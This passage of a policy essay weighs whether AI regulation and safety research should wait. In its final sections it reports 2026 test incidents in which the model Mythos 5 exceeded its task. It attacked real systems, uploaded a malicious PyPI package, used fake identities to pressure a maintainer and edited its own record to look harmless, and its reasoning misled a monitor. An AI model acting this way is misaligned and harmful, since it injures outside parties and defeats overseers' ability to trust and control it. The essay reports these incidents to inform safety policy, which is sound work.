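
The claim that no harm has been shown was also easier to make in 2024. In September 2026 a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), citing incidents in which models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Anyone who makes the claim now has to explain why such incidents do not count, or why existing law is enough to deal with them.

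### Rules that fit badly and stay

Anton Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, makes the best case that it is too early for comprehensive rules. A rule has to target a model, a product that uses it, or the company that made it. The right target depends on how engineers build AI, which keeps changing. A law passed now would probably have the wrong target, create barriers that are hard to remove, and use up political support that a better law will need.

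Leicht's main evidence is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, with the heaviest duties for uses such as screening job applicants. The general-purpose models behind chatbots have no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate duties for them before the Act passed in 2024. The strictest of these depend on how much computation went into training a model. Developers then found that they could also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. He says that this made the new provisions "onerous and confusing", and that a code of practice had to adjust them again.

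So the draft did fit badly, but most of its problems did not last. Legislators reworked it before it became law, and the code of practice allowed further changes. Some problems remain. Winter and Bullock note that the Act still regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. This is a fairly minor nuisance for developers.

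SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, is another common example. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say this limit became more or less obsolete within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its R1 system. But the law would have failed by covering too little. It would not have stopped anyone from building such models, and California would have been no worse protected against them than it was without the law. A rule that covers too much is more worrying. The essay by prof serious warns that engineers may design their systems around a rule, so that repealing it does not undo its effects. That would be a serious problem, although the essay gives no example.

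Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, agree that early rules often address the wrong dangers. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. They still don't think governments should wait, because waiting also shapes how a technology develops, and legislators can change a rule that turns out to be wrong. They concede that in practice rules tend to persist, since agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. They therefore propose making evidence gathering and revision a continuous part of regulation. Giving rules an expiry date would be one simple way to force a review.

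Winter and Bullock share Leicht's worry about premature rules but conclude that governments should start work at once. Their proposal, "radical optionality," is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Companies would report on their most advanced models and publish their safety policies, the law would protect whistleblowers, and an agency would keep legal definitions up to date. Much of this would take little effort. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Their main argument is again about lead time. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that begins only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

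They go too far in saying that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on this because even a 5 per cent chance of doing some good would justify the cost. One could defend nearly any safety measure that way, and experts and political attention are scarce even when money is not.

Winter and Bullock would regulate when it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but people will disagree about when that is. A law could instead name a trigger, an observable event that brings its duties into effect. Leicht doubts this would work. A condition such as the judgment of an expert panel is vague, while developers can manipulate a precise test, for instance by making a dangerous model perform badly on it. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. These are real difficulties, but the difficulty of finding a reliable condition counts equally against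 waiting, because someone who wants to wait for evidence of danger must also be able to recognise it.

### Two postponements

Leicht wrote just after the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Many supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, which is an argument about who should regulate, not when.

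The moratorium was very weak as a call to wait. It commissioned no study of AI's dangers, named no finding that would end it early, and gave no federal agency the job of regulating in the meantime. Congress could have stepped in at any time, but nothing in the proposal made that more likely. The moratorium would also have lasted ten years, and "We Must Act Now" says AI may become radically more powerful in that time, so the states might have regained their powers only afterwards. Leicht thinks it is too early for comprehensive rules, but he opposed the moratorium because he thought AI might require urgent action at any point.

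A bipartisan draft of June 2026 was better in this respect. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The leading AI companies would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits would have produced information during the freeze, and the freeze would have ended soon enough for the states to use it.

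The European Commission had a more defensible reason for delay when it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that explain in detail how to comply were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties would start once the Commission confirmed that the standards or other guidance were available, and in any case by December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

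Finishing the standards is a real "preparatory measure" in Bentham's sense, and anyone could check that it had not been done. The standards were not strictly necessary, because a company can comply with the Act without following them, but without them it has to work out for itself what the law requires. The proposal named a trigger and a latest date, so companies could not put off their duties indefinitely by letting work on the standards drag on. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the plan to revise the Act. Even if those commentators were right, the standards were still unfinished. The proposal is weaker on the fourth question, because the delay harms a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027, and a legislature that has moved a deadline once may do so again.

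### The American debate at the end of 2026

In mid-September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. By 4 December, there were three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

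| Bill | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

According to Hashim and colleagues, the approval required by the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The federal government was therefore already regulating AI in practice, and those who called for waiting were partly asking to leave these arrangements without a statute.

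*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that companies pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would bend the rules to their own advantage, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Sacks had asked in September why these companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

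Sacks could raise both objections in ten years, so neither is about timing. One possible answer to his question is that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. The charge of capture depends on what a particular bill contains. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make it legally harder to block dangerous models. That is a reason to read the companies' proposals closely, whenever they make them.

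By then, people who stress how little we know were asking for specific measures. The observatory essay appeared in October, and in November Esmer and Ozel (2026) called for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*. Both proposals would allow a delay in imposing stricter rules, but someone would have to start building the systems now.

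Most of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so the plan somewhat resembles the proposal to make the swine flu vaccine and store it. The delay also has a fixed end. Whether it needs to be 18 months depends on how quickly a new regulator can hire staff and write standards. The bill's supporters should estimate how long that would take, just as opponents who ask for more time should.

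## The claim that it is too early to work on AI safety

AI safety work is research and engineering to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Unlike a law, which binds people who never asked for it and may be hard to repeal, safety work imposes no rules on anyone, and researchers can drop a project that turns out to be useless. The main disadvantage of starting too early is therefore losing whatever the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere. The harm from starting too late depends on how long solutions take to find. If a solution takes ten years to find and the danger is five years away, extra money in the final year may not help much.

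### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson said in a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that AI would deserve a good deal of effort at some point, but probably not yet. His argument has three premises.

The first argument for waiting is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would be built or how it would fit into the economy. Hanson compared safety researchers to people in the year 1000 trying to solve the problems of nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. Engineers do study failures that have never happened, such as a burst pipe in a nuclear plant, but they need a particular design to work from.

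The second premise is that resources saved now can be spent later. This is true of money but not of a computer scientist's time. Hanson was less worried about the number of researchers than about the attention AI took up among people who think about the future. He also feared that early warnings would use up credibility. Enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that the time for space colonisation is now, and he thought the public might learn to ignore warnings about AI in the same way. Credibility lost through a false alarm is hard to recover, even if researchers later abandon the project.

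The third premise is that problems will appear in concrete form before it is too late. Most things go wrong often and on a small scale, as cars do, so people can learn from the early accidents. Hanson allowed for one exception, in which AI went from weak to overwhelmingly powerful in a single jump and people could influence it only beforehand. He had debated this scenario years earlier with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns of catastrophe from AI, and he considered it possible but overrated. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, and that progress in AI had been no more "lumpy" than progress in other fields.

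How soon safety work needs to start depends on whether AI will arrive suddenly or gradually. Suppose that human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it will come in one unpredictable jump, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving each year, including next year. A ten-year safety project would then have about a 5 per cent chance of finishing too late even if it started today, and there would be no warning sign to wait for. If progress is smooth, AI might arrive 10 per cent sooner or later than expected, and the project could safely wait for more than a century. Hanson thought the smooth case much closer to the truth, and put human-level AI at least a century away.

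Hanson's argument differs from the procrastinator's because he gave reasons and said what would change his mind. He would reconsider if shown single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, such as a new architecture that made it ten or a hundred times better. He also thought that between ten and a hundred people should always be working on the problem, partly to judge whether the time had come for more. He suggested a "tracking system" to alert everyone else, but did not say what reading should trigger the alert. He did not object to safety research on existing techniques if those techniques were likely to produce human-level AI within twenty years.

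Hanson has not abandoned this view in his later writing. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) complained that nobody in the debate had engaged with him for years. Afterwards he still maintained that AI was improving gradually and that no existing system looked inclined to seize power.

### Mars and the aliens

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had already made a famous, cruder version of the claim in 2015. He said that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison assumes without evidence that the danger is remote, and it leaves out how long preparation would take.

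The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution would take to prepare, as well as on when the danger would arrive. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there, because the world was already spending heavily on making AI more capable.

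Russell has also compared advanced AI to aliens who are due to land in thirty years, for whom we would obviously start preparing today. Hanson could answer that we would know when the aliens were coming, whereas people in the year 1000 did not know what was coming or when. In 2015 people could reasonably disagree about which comparison was closer, but neither is much use now that researchers can study capable AI systems directly.

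### Which work to do early

"Safety work" covers several activities, which need not all start at the same time. The philosopher Toby Ord accepted Hanson's first premise in his 2014 piece *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calling the problem "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making AI safe may find that she chose the wrong risk or approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades ahead was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

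But he listed other kinds of work that are worth more when done early:

- Choosing a direction, because a mistake costs more the longer people follow it.
- Training, because people then have more years in which to use their skills.
- Recruiting and raising money, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord guessed that an hour spent this way could yield a hundred hours of work later.
- Research in which each stage depends on the last, because extra people at the end cannot do all the stages at once. Ord was least sure about this one, since examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

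Ord's numbers are guesses, but his list shows where he and Hanson disagree. Both would have left most direct research until later, but Hanson called it "crazy" to build a field long before anyone needs it. Ord thought this was among the best things to do early, because people and money can move to another problem if the first choice proves wrong. Hanson's fear of false alarms is a good reply to Ord, who himself warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

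Ord based his timing on a survey of experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended a decade of general preparation, followed by more specific research in later decades. The first decade ended in 2024, so the more specific research is now due even on his schedule. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that we can plan for that uncertainty without waiting for it to end.

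### Waiting for a signal

Hanson's tracking system would be useful only if people acted on its warning. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that people would never agree on such a warning. He described a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky said that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it lets people leave without looking foolish. He expected signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to be like the smoke, which people hesitate to act on when others ignore it.

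Yudkowsky also argued that experts can misjudge how close a technology is until shortly before it arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. But the cases show that a breakthrough can seem distant even to the people about to make it.

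Surveys of AI researchers were no more reassuring. In one, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked when all occupations could be automated, said 121 years. Hanson had noticed a similar inconsistency and preferred the longer estimates, because he thought people are more realistic when they think about concrete obstacles. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real estimate. His view is more convincing, because an estimate that nearly triples when the question is reworded is a poor reason to put off safety work for long.

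Yudkowsky's test for people who want to wait is close to Bentham's. In his example, anyone who would do nothing yet about approaching aliens should have a schedule of what to do and when, and someone without one is "just procrastinating". He had seen donors plan to give "next year" and then say the same thing a year later. He therefore advised anyone who meant to work on AGI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and to publish it.

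His argument shows at most that no sign will convince everyone. A laboratory or a funder can choose which sign it will act on, and act while others are still arguing. He was also writing about signs that AGI is near, whereas Hanson was waiting for AI systems to go wrong in concrete ways. Such failures may happen sooner and are easier to recognise.

### What went wrong in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43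 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

The conditions were unusual. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents misbehaved in some runs without it. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions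 were real.

Its researchers later examined that last point by recreating the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

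Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four other cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

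Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After rerunning parts of the record with altered evidence, it also blamed the models for recklessness and for favouring conclusions that let them continue. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet Anthropic found no concealment in these four cases, no goals beyond the assigned task and no new kind of misalignment. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

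Hanson said that one should deal with actual problems when they appear, and these failures meet that condition. They occurred in particular systems, and researchers can reproduce them and try to reduce them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. None of this shows that AI systems are plotting to take over, or that ordinary users face the same behaviour.

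The incidents also support part of Hanson's third premise, since the problems appeared while they were still small enough to contain. But UK AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and its attempts to check the models' stated beliefs against their internal workings produced only weak evidence. Anthropic might have learned more with better tools, but these have to exist before an incident occurs. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly urges people to study AI's possible effects now, so that they do not discover the harm too late to avert it.

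### Leaving the work to AI

A newer reason to wait is that AI may soon do safety research better and more cheaply than people can. Ord had already noted that early research might have been easier with tools built later, and AI could be such a tool.

AI already does some safety work. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by its model Claude. People could hardly have read so many. But an earlier search, which also relied on AI, missed a set of records that included one of the four incidents. Anthropic found those records only while collecting others to share with METR.

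People also have to check the work they hand over to a model, and the model's account of its reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the PyPI case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

So it makes sense to leave some work to AI, especially where people can easily check the result and a few months' delay would do little harm. For the rest, people who want to wait could name a trigger, such as an AI monitor catching every incident in a set of test cases like the PyPI one. Until then, people have to develop ways of checking AI's work and train researchers who can judge it. By Ord's reasoning, both jobs should come early, since every later project, by people or AI, would benefit.
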